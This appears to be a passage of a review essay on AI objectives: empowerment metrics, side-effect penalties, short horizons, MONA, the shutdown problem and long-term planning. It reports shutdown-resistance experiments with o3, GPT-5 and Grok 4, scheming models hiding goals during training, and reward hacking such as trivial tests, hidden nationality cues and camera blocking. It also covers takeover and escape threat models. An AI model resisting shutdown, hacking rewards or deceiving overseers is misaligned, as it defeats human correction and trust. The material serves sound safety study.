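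The assistant never has to infer what the program is for, though the language model predicts the text from what the person has already written, which may reveal much about the goal. The designer still has to choose the threshold. A lower one saves more typing but leaves more decisions to the assistant.

### Power as the number of goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals. A possible goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The AI estimates the probability p that the person would reach each goal if they had it, and calculates

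power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The measure squares the probability of reaching each goal, which rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, gives 0 bits.

This measure deals with the encryption machine. Suppose a person faces 1,024 buttons, each of which brings about a different outcome. The channel capacity is 10 bits whether or not the buttons are labelled. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, labelled buttons are also worth 10 bits if the person never makes a mistake, but unlabelled buttons are worth −10 bits, because the person reaches any given goal with a probability of only 1/1,024. An AI that maximises this measure therefore has a reason to label the buttons and ensure that they work as labelled.

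It also has a reason to limit the number of options, because people make mistakes. If the person is e^β times as likely to pick the intended option as each other option, the best number of options is about e^β − 1. For β = 3 that is 19, and the person then picks the right option only slightly more than half the time. A channel-capacity maximiser would offer as many options as it could.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from a list of desirable properties and works out when an AI would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and discounts the future with γ = 0.99 per step. The AI should then ask for one confirmation before acting, which lowers the share of wrong actions from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. A second confirmation isn't worth the delay. An AI that used the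 discounted channel capacity of Myers and colleagues would obey at once.

The 2025 paper also includes a small experiment in which a locked door separates a person from a green square they want to reach. The robot doesn't know the person's goal and counts every open square as a possible one. It uses γ = 0.99 for both the person and itself. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of subgoals, but the experiment used only one discount factor, so it doesn't show how the robot's behaviour depends on the horizon.

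The AI never learns what anyone wants, but its designers still have to make value judgments. The 2026 version has six parameters for these judgments. Two are discount factors, one for how soon people reach their goals and one for how soon the AI gives them power. If the first factor is 0.99, a goal 100 steps away contributes 13 percent as much to the sum as one the person can reach now. At 0.9, it contributes less than a billionth as much. The other four parameters set how strongly the AI prefers reliability and avoids unequal power between people, unequal power over time, and uncertainty.

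The parameter for inequality between people, ξ, determines who may lose power so that others can gain it. With ξ = 1, no gain by one other person who has 1 bit of power can justify taking someone's last choice between two options, but large enough gains by two such people can. Protecting that choice against any gains by n such people requires 2^ξ − 1 ≥ n, so for a million people ξ must be about 20.

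The list of possible goals matters as much as the parameters. Suppose an AI can open either a door to a library and a workshop, or a gate to a garden where a person can let in any number of sheep from 0 to 97. If each number of sheep is a separate goal, the gate offers 6.6 bits and the door offers 1 bit. If the garden counts as one goal, the gate offers 0 bits and the door is better. Thorstad's objection about Dreamland, a network of states that differ only in how many sheep an agent counts, therefore applies to objectives that promote human power as well as to predictions of power-seeking.

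Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviour people may not want. An AI might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. It would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour would be undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased human power by their measure. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

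### Penalties for closing off options

An AI can also do an ordinary task while trying not to damage anything that people might want later. In 2020 Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*. The designer names the main task and adds auxiliary goals, which may be random. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing. It then subtracts a penalty from the action's reward in proportion to the average size of the changes, counting gains as well as losses.

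Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for an errand if it cuts across a flower bed and 9 if it walks around. Crossing changes how well it could achieve ten auxiliary goals by 0.4 on average, and walking around changes this by 0.05. If the penalty is λ times this average change, the robot compares 10 − 0.4λ with 9 − 0.05λ. It walks around only if λ is above about 2.9.

In small grid worlds, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that random auxiliary goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects while still doing its task. The earlier bound on reversible mistakes helps explain why. A change the agent can undo in one step alters what it can achieve for any goal by at most one step's reward, while the possible effect of a permanent change grows with γ. So a high discount factor concentrates the penalty on irreversible choices, even if nobody has listed which ones matter.

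Heitzig and Potham point out that such penalties measure which options an action closes off from the agent's perspective, not what people can still do. A robot that locked someone's keys in a safe only it could open would hardly change its own options, so its penalty would be small. It would also have little reason to free a person trapped behind blocks, since doing nothing brings no penalty. But unlike a maximiser of human empowerment, it would have no reason to stop people spending their money.

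Also in 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for still being able to complete possible future tasks after it finishes the present one. If it breaks a vase, it can't later do any task that needs the vase. But this reward can make the agent interfere with other people. In one of their grid worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do any task that needs it, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away.

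Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the agent's situation with a *baseline*, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. A future task counts only if it would also have been possible under the baseline. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The vase would have survived, so breaking it still counts against the agent. They proved that this method removes the incentive to interfere when the world is deterministic.

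Designers must also choose the baseline before the agent can act. If the baseline is inaction and a fire is already spreading, tasks that need the burning building don't count, so the agent has no reason to save it. They also have to name the present task, the range of future tasks, the weight of future tasks compared with the present one, and a discount factor for how quickly the agent should be able to complete future tasks.

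### Exploring before there is a goal

In *reward-free exploration*, an agent learns how its environment works before it receives any goal. Chi Jin and colleagues set out a version with guarantees in 2020. The agent first explores without any reward for a number of H-step episodes. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from the data it has collected. Their method makes each state a temporary goal, learns how to reach it, and uses the resulting policies to try every action in every state that isn't too hard to reach.

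With S states and A actions, the number of episodes that is enough to bring the regret below ε grows in proportion to

S²A/ε²

times a power of H, apart from logarithmic factors. The same data then work for any number of reward functions. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general, because the number of episodes has to grow at least as fast as S²AH²/ε².

For 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps and a regret of 1 out of a possible 20, that last expression is 16 million. Doubling the number of states quadruples it. If the agent knows its reward function in advance, doubling the states only doubles the number of episodes it needs, because it can ignore states that are irrelevant to its goal. Preparing for every goal therefore takes more episodes as the number of states grows, but the number of episodes doesn't depend on which goal the agent is eventually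 given.

This means low regret for every goal in a very broad class, and the goals need not have anything in common. The agent gains the ability to plan, which resembles the second kind of power Turner and colleagues defined, based on the plans an agent knows how to find. The designer still has to specify the list of states, the length of an episode and the acceptable regret. If the list doesn't distinguish ripe apples from unripe ones, the agent can't later plan for a goal that depends on the difference.

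The guarantee also depends on starting afresh after each episode, because the agent can try everything only if nothing it does in one episode affects the next. Without a fresh start, an agent in an orchard with only enough wood for one tool could use up the wood while finding out what it was for.

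## AI objectives with a short horizon

An AI that empowers people has to prepare for whatever they may want later. Designers could instead give an AI a goal that covers only the near future, such as making today's deliveries. They would not have to specify what it should want in the year 3000, and the AI would gain nothing from a power-seeking plan that took years to produce results.

A low discount factor, γ, can give an AI a short horizon. Suppose an AI earns a reward of 1 per step by doing its job. It could instead spend k steps taking over other computers, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn 10 per step forever. The takeover is worthwhile if 10γᵏ exceeds 1. This holds for k up to 229 at γ = 0.99, 21 at γ = 0.9 and 3 at γ = 0.5.

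Discounting still leaves an incentive for quick takeovers. The designer chooses γ, but k, the number of steps a takeover needs, depends on the AI's abilities. A more capable system might need 10 steps where an earlier one needed 50. A larger reward also justifies a longer wait. If the takeover brought 1,000 per step, it would be worth waiting up to 65 steps for at γ = 0.9. A strict cut-off, which ignores everything after a set number of steps, removes the incentive to pursue later rewards, however large, but the AI can still have an incentive to pursue rewards that arrive before the cut-off.

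An AI may also have a reason to resist shutdown within a single task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 AI models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Shutdown would only have stopped them from finishing the list, so a horizon as short as the task would not have removed their reason to resist.

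The experiment is weak evidence of a general urge to survive, because the models were instructed to finish the problems. When they were also instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

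A short horizon also gives an agent less reason to avoid lasting damage. Suppose an agent picks one apple per step and can take one extra apple now by damaging the tree so that it stops bearing fruit ten steps later. At γ = 0.9 the lost apples are worth about 3.5 apples now, so the agent leaves the tree alone. At γ = 0.5 they are worth about 0.002, so it takes the extra apple. If the owners of this second agent want fruit next year, they have to protect the tree some other way.

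### Goals that outlast the training episode

Designers control the horizon of the training process, but the system may learn a goal with a different horizon. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines an *episode* as the stretch of time that training directly pushes a model to care about, so training never penalises the model for ignoring what happens afterwards. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, an episode can last at most six months, because nothing after 1 July can affect the updates to the model.

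In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If both goals earn the same reward during training, the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns, and training might produce the second because it is simpler. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens a trillion years from now.

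A model with such a goal may behave well in training for the wrong reason. Carlsmith describes a hypothetical robot, from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that wants to go to place B. Its developers train it to go to place A for two episodes, then let it run for three more without training. If the robot goes to B in the first two episodes, training will change its goal, so it goes to A twice and then to B three times.

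A robot that cared only about the current episode would go to B immediately, and the developers would see the problem. Short-horizon goals are therefore easier to test for, even when they are the wrong goals. But Carlsmith warns that if an episode is long, a model may still hide its goal to avoid being stopped before the episode ends.

The discount factor used in training therefore doesn't show how far ahead the trained system's own goal extends. A low discount factor removes one pressure towards long-term goals, but they could still arise in other ways.

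### Long tasks in short steps

Much useful work takes many steps and produces its benefit only at the end. An agent that looks one step ahead can still do this work if an evaluator scores each step by how promising it seems. The evaluator's score then replaces the value function.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

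r(s, a) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V reflects the rewards that the agent's later actions bring. MONA trains it to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the evaluator's approval of the action, given without seeing its results. MONA does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, none of which would be enough on its own. Under ordinary training, an agent may learn to prepare a trick in step 1 because the trick earns a reward in step 2. Under MONA, the preparation earns nothing unless the evaluator approves of it. An evaluator who sees no good reason for the preparation can withhold approval without recognising the trick.

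Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned a reward for each test it passed. A fixed language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

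In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

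The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to use the tone of the summary in its decision. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, agents that optimised one step ahead did the task as intended, but agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

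Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives results from a version that Farquhar and colleagues ran with neural networks. Ordinary training ended with 91.5 percent hacking and 7.7 percent intended behaviour, compared with no hacking and 99.9 percent intended behaviour for MONA. Heath's own programs set γ to 1 and shorten the horizon by cutting each run into pieces, so an agent can have a very short horizon without discounting.

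### The evaluator's final goal

The MONA agent doesn't need to be given the distant aim, but the approval has to reflect it. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers wrote down the intended reward, which was 1 for the first box and −1 for each later box. They solved the whole task for that reward and used the resulting value function as the approval, so the approval encoded the entire goal. When they removed the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

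Heath replaced this perfect approval with evaluators that learned from examples. With the best of these, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might improve the result or bring hacking back. Heath also notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

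MONA can work even when the approval leaves something out. In the programming experiment, the fixed model didn't account for how much of the problem the tests covered, and MONA still worked. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that if the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the agent's action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the value of continuing with the best possible plan, the MONA agent's plan is also the best possible.

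Suppose a MONA agent in an orchard has only enough wood to make one tool, either an apple-picker or a banana-picker. An evaluator who expects people to want apples will approve the first cut towards an apple-picker, and one who expects them to want bananas will approve a different cut. An evaluator with no view about which fruit people will want can't tell which cut is progress. The agent's first step therefore depends on a final goal as much as it would with a long horizon, but the goal is now in the evaluator's judgement.

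If one tool could pick either fruit, the evaluator could approve building it before anyone had chosen between them, as in the earlier tool-building example. The same first step suits either choice because the tool works for both fruits, and the agent's short horizon has no bearing on this. The evaluator, or whoever designs the approval, must still look far enough ahead to see that the tool is worth building.

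An evaluator might try to avoid such judgements by waiting to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, because the fixed copy responded to it.

They therefore rank evaluators by how much each one's approval depends on outcomes. The safest evaluator asks whether an action would help them complete the task themselves. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does. Evaluators can also consult a prediction market or run simulations, but both bring back some incentive to hack. Waiting for the real results and rewarding the agent accordingly is ordinary reinforcement learning.

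An agent trained on an evaluator's judgement won't learn good plans that the evaluator can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a mistake, so a human evaluator would probably not have approved it. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

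MONA also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. In a single step, an agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. It can try to mislead the evaluator about its current action. It may even carry out a multi-step hack by accident if each step happens to earn a good score.

Another risk is that the agent adopts the distant aim itself. Carlsmith considers a company that rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. If the evaluators are good enough, the model might earn the most reward by pursuing long-term profit, even though training never measures that profit. The MONA experiments measured what agents did on their tasks, so they don't show whether this happens. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may pursue hacks for reasons that their training neither rewards nor removes.

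### The same score under ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses are

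γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

If the score is zero when the run ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), because every later state's score is added once and subtracted once. In an endless run, the same holds if γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. Since the agent can't change its starting state, the bonuses change every plan's total by the same amount.

Suppose a student can work today and earn 1, or study today and earn 10 tomorrow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, studying is worth 9 today. A mistaken evaluator assigns a score of 5 to having worked and 0 to having studied, the start and the end. With these scores included, working earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 today, but the student loses 5 tomorrow, which is worth 4.5 today. The totals for working and studying are still 1 and 9, so a student who counts both days studies.

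A student trained to maximise only today's reward would see 5.5 for working and 0 for studying, and would work. With a correct score of 10 for having studied and 0 for having worked, the same student would see 9 for studying and 1 for working, and would study. The evaluator's score never changes the far-sighted student's best plan, but it can change what the short-sighted student does.

An evaluator's mistakes may therefore slow learning under potential-based shaping, but under MONA they can change the policy that training favours. However, potential-based shaping does not correct errors in the original reward. If blocking the camera earns the most reward before shaping, it still earns the most afterwards.

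### What patient agents would pay to avoid shutdown

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley asks how to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of the paper's theorems suggests that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed.

The theorem represents how well an agent achieves its goal at each step by a number. Suppose the agent would give up an amount e at an early step to gain ke at a later one, but would not accept a gain of e early in return for a loss of le later. At least one of these statements is then true:

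- The agent prefers giving up e early, staying on and gaining ke later to keeping e and being shut down before the later step.
- The agent prefers being shut down before the later step to gaining e early, staying on and losing le later.

In the first case the agent would give something up to prevent shutdown, and in the second it would give something up to cause it. The proof starts from the agent's preference between staying on and being shut down before it makes either trade. If it prefers staying on, it must also prefer staying on with a profitable trade to shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, it must also prefer shutdown to staying on with a bad trade. If it is indifferent, both conclusions hold.

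The theorem assumes that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, that its preferences are transitive, and that those preferences don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if it does equally well at each step and shutdown occurs at the same time in both. Thornley is exploring agents that violate the first assumption because they have no preference between some outcomes.

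In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts would rather find 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. It would therefore give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding any at the second step. An agent that discounts exponentially and wants as many facts as possible would do this only if γ is above about 0.495. To prevent the shutdown, it would give up as many as 90 facts at γ = 0.9 and 30 at γ = 0.3, but none at γ = 0.

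The theorem is about which outcomes an agent prefers, so it doesn't show that the agent will be able to stop the shutdown by making that sacrifice. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but expects less patient agents to be less useful. The approach therefore depends on whether tampering with the button would always require a greater sacrifice than a useful agent would accept.

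With MONA, an agent's usefulness depends less on its patience, because the evaluator can supply the foresight the agent lacks. An agent that maximises only its present score would not give up any of it to stay on later. But if the evaluator approves of disabling the off button, perhaps because an interruption would delay the project, the agent has a reason to do it immediately. Whoever sets the evaluator's goal must therefore decide how much finishing the work matters compared with allowing people to stop it.

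### Restrictions on long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose a legal ban on building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. They argue that these agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this.

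The robot that goes to A during training passes the test because it is planning for what comes afterwards, so a good result doesn't distinguish it from a robot that wants to go to A. A ban avoids this problem, and regulators don't have to know an agent's final goal to apply it. If many long-term goals give capable agents a reason to escape control, the length of a plan may be a better warning sign than its purpose.

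But regulators would have to decide which systems are long-term planners. A developer's records could mislead them, because a model trained in ten-minute episodes might still have learned a goal without an end date. A MONA agent raises the opposite problem, since it optimises one step at a time but could complete a project lasting years. Banning it would deprive developers of a method designed to make long projects safer, but if regulators exempted it, they would still have to examine its evaluator, which might be another AI that predicts consequences years ahead.

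Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance, and that we need better evidence of how much resistance to expect before deciding whether they are worthwhile. As with power-seeking, an agent's other goals could outweigh its reason to resist shutdown, and the shutdown experiments involved no significant harm. A ban on capable long-term planners would also sacrifice performance, because some valuable work requires long plans.

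*Position* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. This differs from limiting how far ahead they look. An AI that drafted a fifty-year plan for a power grid but needed a person's consent for every action would look far ahead while doing little by itself. An AI that traded shares all day without supervision might look only minutes ahead but take thousands of actions before anyone checked them.

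## Long-term plans for society without a named destination

An AI with a short horizon leaves planning for the distant future to people. Their laws, dams and space programmes may affect people living thousands of years from now, and nobody can ask those future people what they want. Planners can try to describe the future those people should have, or look for steps that would be useful for many different futures.

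### Expanding first and choosing later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued that civilisations with very different aims could take almost the same first steps into space. He imagined two civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts, who devote no resources to happiness, by doing the same until they reach the most distant galaxies available and only then creating the lives they value.

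Both civilisations would send out probes that build copies of themselves from the matter they find. The Eudaimonians' probes would also carry instructions to create happy lives later. Shulman suggests that these instructions might add one part in a billion to the information a probe has to store anyway, and slow its journey by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. If each side got half of the reachable universe, the Eudaimonians would achieve half of what they could have achieved alone.

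The argument only works if the race has an end. If there were always more galaxies to reach, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones, however small the difference in speed. Shulman points out that the race does end, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach. That boundary also limits waste. Both civilisations might at first dismantle whole solar systems to make their probes slightly faster, but the Eudaimonians would stop once few unclaimed galaxies remained.

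The instructions would have to survive billions of years of copying, and Shulman expects error-correcting codes to protect them. A commenter added that the Eudaimonians would have to defend what they had settled, and that somebody would have to build a lasting goal into the probes without personally gaining from it. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

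The Eudaimonians can therefore postpone their spending, but they may have to fix their values before the first launch. Shulman mentions the alternative of sending probes that obey later orders. Suppose the probes travel at 99 percent of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a radio message sent 10 million years after the launch would arrive at about the same time as the probes. The senders could spend that time deciding what they want. But they would have to decide at launch whose orders the probes should obey, and if their descendants split into rival groups, that decision could settle the final goal.

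### Flexible influence

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to people competing with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much *flexible influence*, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. If people start with 60 percent of the world's resources and invest as well as the AI systems do, they should still have about 60 percent when they decide what they want.

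Christiano lists many ways this could fail, one of which is that some goals are easier to pursue than others. Developers may find it easier to build AI systems for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and large groups may find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. An AI that maximises a company's recorded profit could then gain an advantage over one that is supposed to help people live well.

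Conflict creates other exceptions because one side's loss isn't always the other's gain. A group could threaten to destroy what everyone else values, or benefit from other people's efforts to prevent extinction without contributing. Besides influence, people also want to stay alive and to keep in touch with the rest of the world without losing their sanity. An AI may be able to gain influence without protecting anything as fragile as human life or sanity.

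Impatience can also reduce people's share. Christiano suggests considering only people's preferences about the long term, and accepts that those who care less about it will start with less influence over it. If people spent half of their 60 percent on themselves now and the AI systems saved everything, people would own about 43 percent of what remained. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that this loss could matter a great deal if people later wished they had cared more about the long term.

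Dai also saw a conflict between respecting people's short-term preferences and competing well over the long term. An AI that respects its user's preferences may also respect the user's mistakes, which a rival can exploit. Christiano replied that the user's short-term preference could be for the AI to gain flexible influence on the user's behalf. The user then doesn't have to name a final goal, but this relies on the AI knowing which resources will be useful later and giving the user control of them.

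### When waiting is worth its cost

Economists have studied a smaller version of the problem, in which people can preserve something now and decide later whether they want it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop land when nobody yet knows what leaving it wild would be worth. The land can be developed later but can't be restored once developed, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

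*The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) sets out a simple two-period version. Suppose a dam would flood a valley forever. It would bring a benefit of 1 to the present generation and 5 to the next, who will take over in 30 years. There is a 40 percent chance that the next generation will treasure the valley, in which case leaving it dry would be worth 12 to them. Otherwise, leaving it dry would be worth nothing.

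If both generations count equally, the expected values are:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Never build | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 |
| Let the next generation decide | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8 |

A planner would build the dam if they had to decide today, but should leave the decision to the next generation if they can wait.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, attributes the advantage of waiting to the value of information. If the next generation had to choose without knowing whether it would treasure the valley, its best choice would be to build, which has a value of 5. Knowing beforehand would raise the value to 7.8, so the information is worth 2.8. The present generation loses 1 by waiting, so the net gain is 1.8.

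Discounting can reverse the verdict. If the next generation's benefits count ρ times as much as the present generation's, waiting is better only when

7.8ρ > 1 + 5ρ,

which requires ρ above about 0.36. Over 30 years, that corresponds to a discount rate below about 3.5 percent a year. At 2 percent, waiting is worth 4.3 and building now is worth 3.8. At 5 percent, waiting is worth 1.8 and building now is worth 2.2.

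A greater loss from waiting has the same effect. Without discounting, the planner should build now if the dam would bring the present generation a benefit of more than 2.8, perhaps because it urgently needs the electricity. The planner should also build now if the chance that the next generation will treasure the valley is below 1 in 7. So the planner has to say which preferences the next generation might have, how likely each one is, and how strong it would be, but doesn't have to know which it will have.

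According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the case for waiting requires an opportunity to learn. If the next generation would be just as unsure about the valley, waiting would be worth only 5, and the planner should build now.

Preservation can also involve unrecoverable costs. Heyes and Kapur cite earlier work on equipment for reducing pollution, which may have no other use if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In such cases, both preserving and not preserving can have irreversible consequences, so the wish to keep options open doesn't automatically favour the environment.

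Postponed decisions can also pile up. In Heyes and Kapur's main model, an organisation can carry out only a limited number of projects at once. If it postpones a project, it may never return to it, or may do so only by delaying a more urgent one. The more important its future projects are likely to be, the stronger its reason to deal with the current project now.

### What a preference for flexibility leaves open

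The planner in the valley needed a list of possible preferences. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts instead with how a person ranks menus, knowing they will later choose one item from the menu they pick. A diner who is unsure whether they will want fish or steak may prefer a menu with both to a menu with only one, while a diner who is sure to want fish gains nothing from the added steak.

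Kreps assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding steak to a menu doesn't help, it still won't help after other dishes join the menu. With a finite number of dishes, anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks menus as though they were using the formula

V(x) = the sum, over possible future tastes s, of the highest u(a, s) available on menu x,

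where u(a, s) is the value of dish a to someone with taste s. The diner never has to name these tastes, because Kreps's theorem derives a suitable list from the ranking. More than one list can fit the same ranking.

The first condition ranks two menus only when one contains everything on the other. It ranks fish and steak above fish alone, but it doesn't rank fish and steak against lamb and rice. A society choosing between two irreversible paths often faces the second kind of choice, because each path opens some futures and closes others. To choose, the society needs to know how much it might want each future.

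Uncertainty about what future people will value doesn't always justify saving more for them. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, studied a resource such as oil, which benefits people only when they use it up. At some unknown date, people may start to value its use more or less. If the possible increase and decrease balance on average, the best plan is the same as if preferences would never change.

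A cake shared between two generations shows why. Suppose the present generation eats an amount c for a benefit of √c, and the next eats the rest for a benefit of w√(1 − c), where w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The next generation will eat everything left to it whatever w is, so learning w doesn't change its choice. Only the average of w matters, and because that average is 1, each generation should get half. If w were equally likely to be 1 or 1.5, the average would be 1.25 and the present generation should eat 39 percent. Waiting was valuable in the valley because the next generation could respond to what it learned.

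Beltratti and colleagues also considered a resource that people value both for using it and for having it, such as a forest. Uncertainty about future preferences can either raise or lower the amount of such a resource worth preserving. If there is a small chance that people will come to value the forest more and a large chance that they will value it less, the planner should preserve less than if preferences were fixed.

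The discount rate also affects how much forest the planner should keep. If preferences don't change, the planner stops cutting when the yearly benefit of leaving one more hectare standing equals the discount rate times the benefit of cutting it. Suppose cutting a hectare brings a benefit of 1 when nobody is cutting any others, and an extra hectare in a forest of S hectares brings 1/S a year. The planner should then keep 100 hectares at a discount rate of 1 percent, but only 20 at 5 percent.

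### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity wait before taking its largest irreversible steps. In Ord's plan, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level. It then spends a long time working out what is worth wanting before committing to projects such as settling other stars. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists suggested lengths for this period, from centuries to perhaps a million years.

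MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and argued that this would be a tiny loss for a species that might last for billions of years. If all years count equally, 10,000 years is only a thousandth of a percent of a billion. But at a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, a benefit that arrives after 10,000 years counts about 1/22,000 as much as the same benefit today.

A small yearly risk that the waiting will break down has the same effect. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, notes that a group might decide to settle the galaxy before its rivals could. The more likely this seems, the less anyone else gains by waiting. An agreement to wait that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken each year would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A group that left at the start could be nearly 10,000 light-years ahead by the time the others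 finished reflecting, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

Stocker also doubts that humanity could make itself safe first without making the decisions it wanted to postpone. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or one dominant power, and either could be hard to undo. MacAskill allows that people might have enhanced their intelligence before the reflection begins, but whether to change human nature is one of the questions the reflection should answer.

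Stocker considers shortening the wait with a computer powerful enough to complete the whole reflection in days, but says people could still make irreversible mistakes while building it. More thought also may not produce agreement. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker argues that several ways of life may each be worth choosing but incompatible. If so, the reflection could help people understand the choice, but it would not reveal a single destination that suited everyone.

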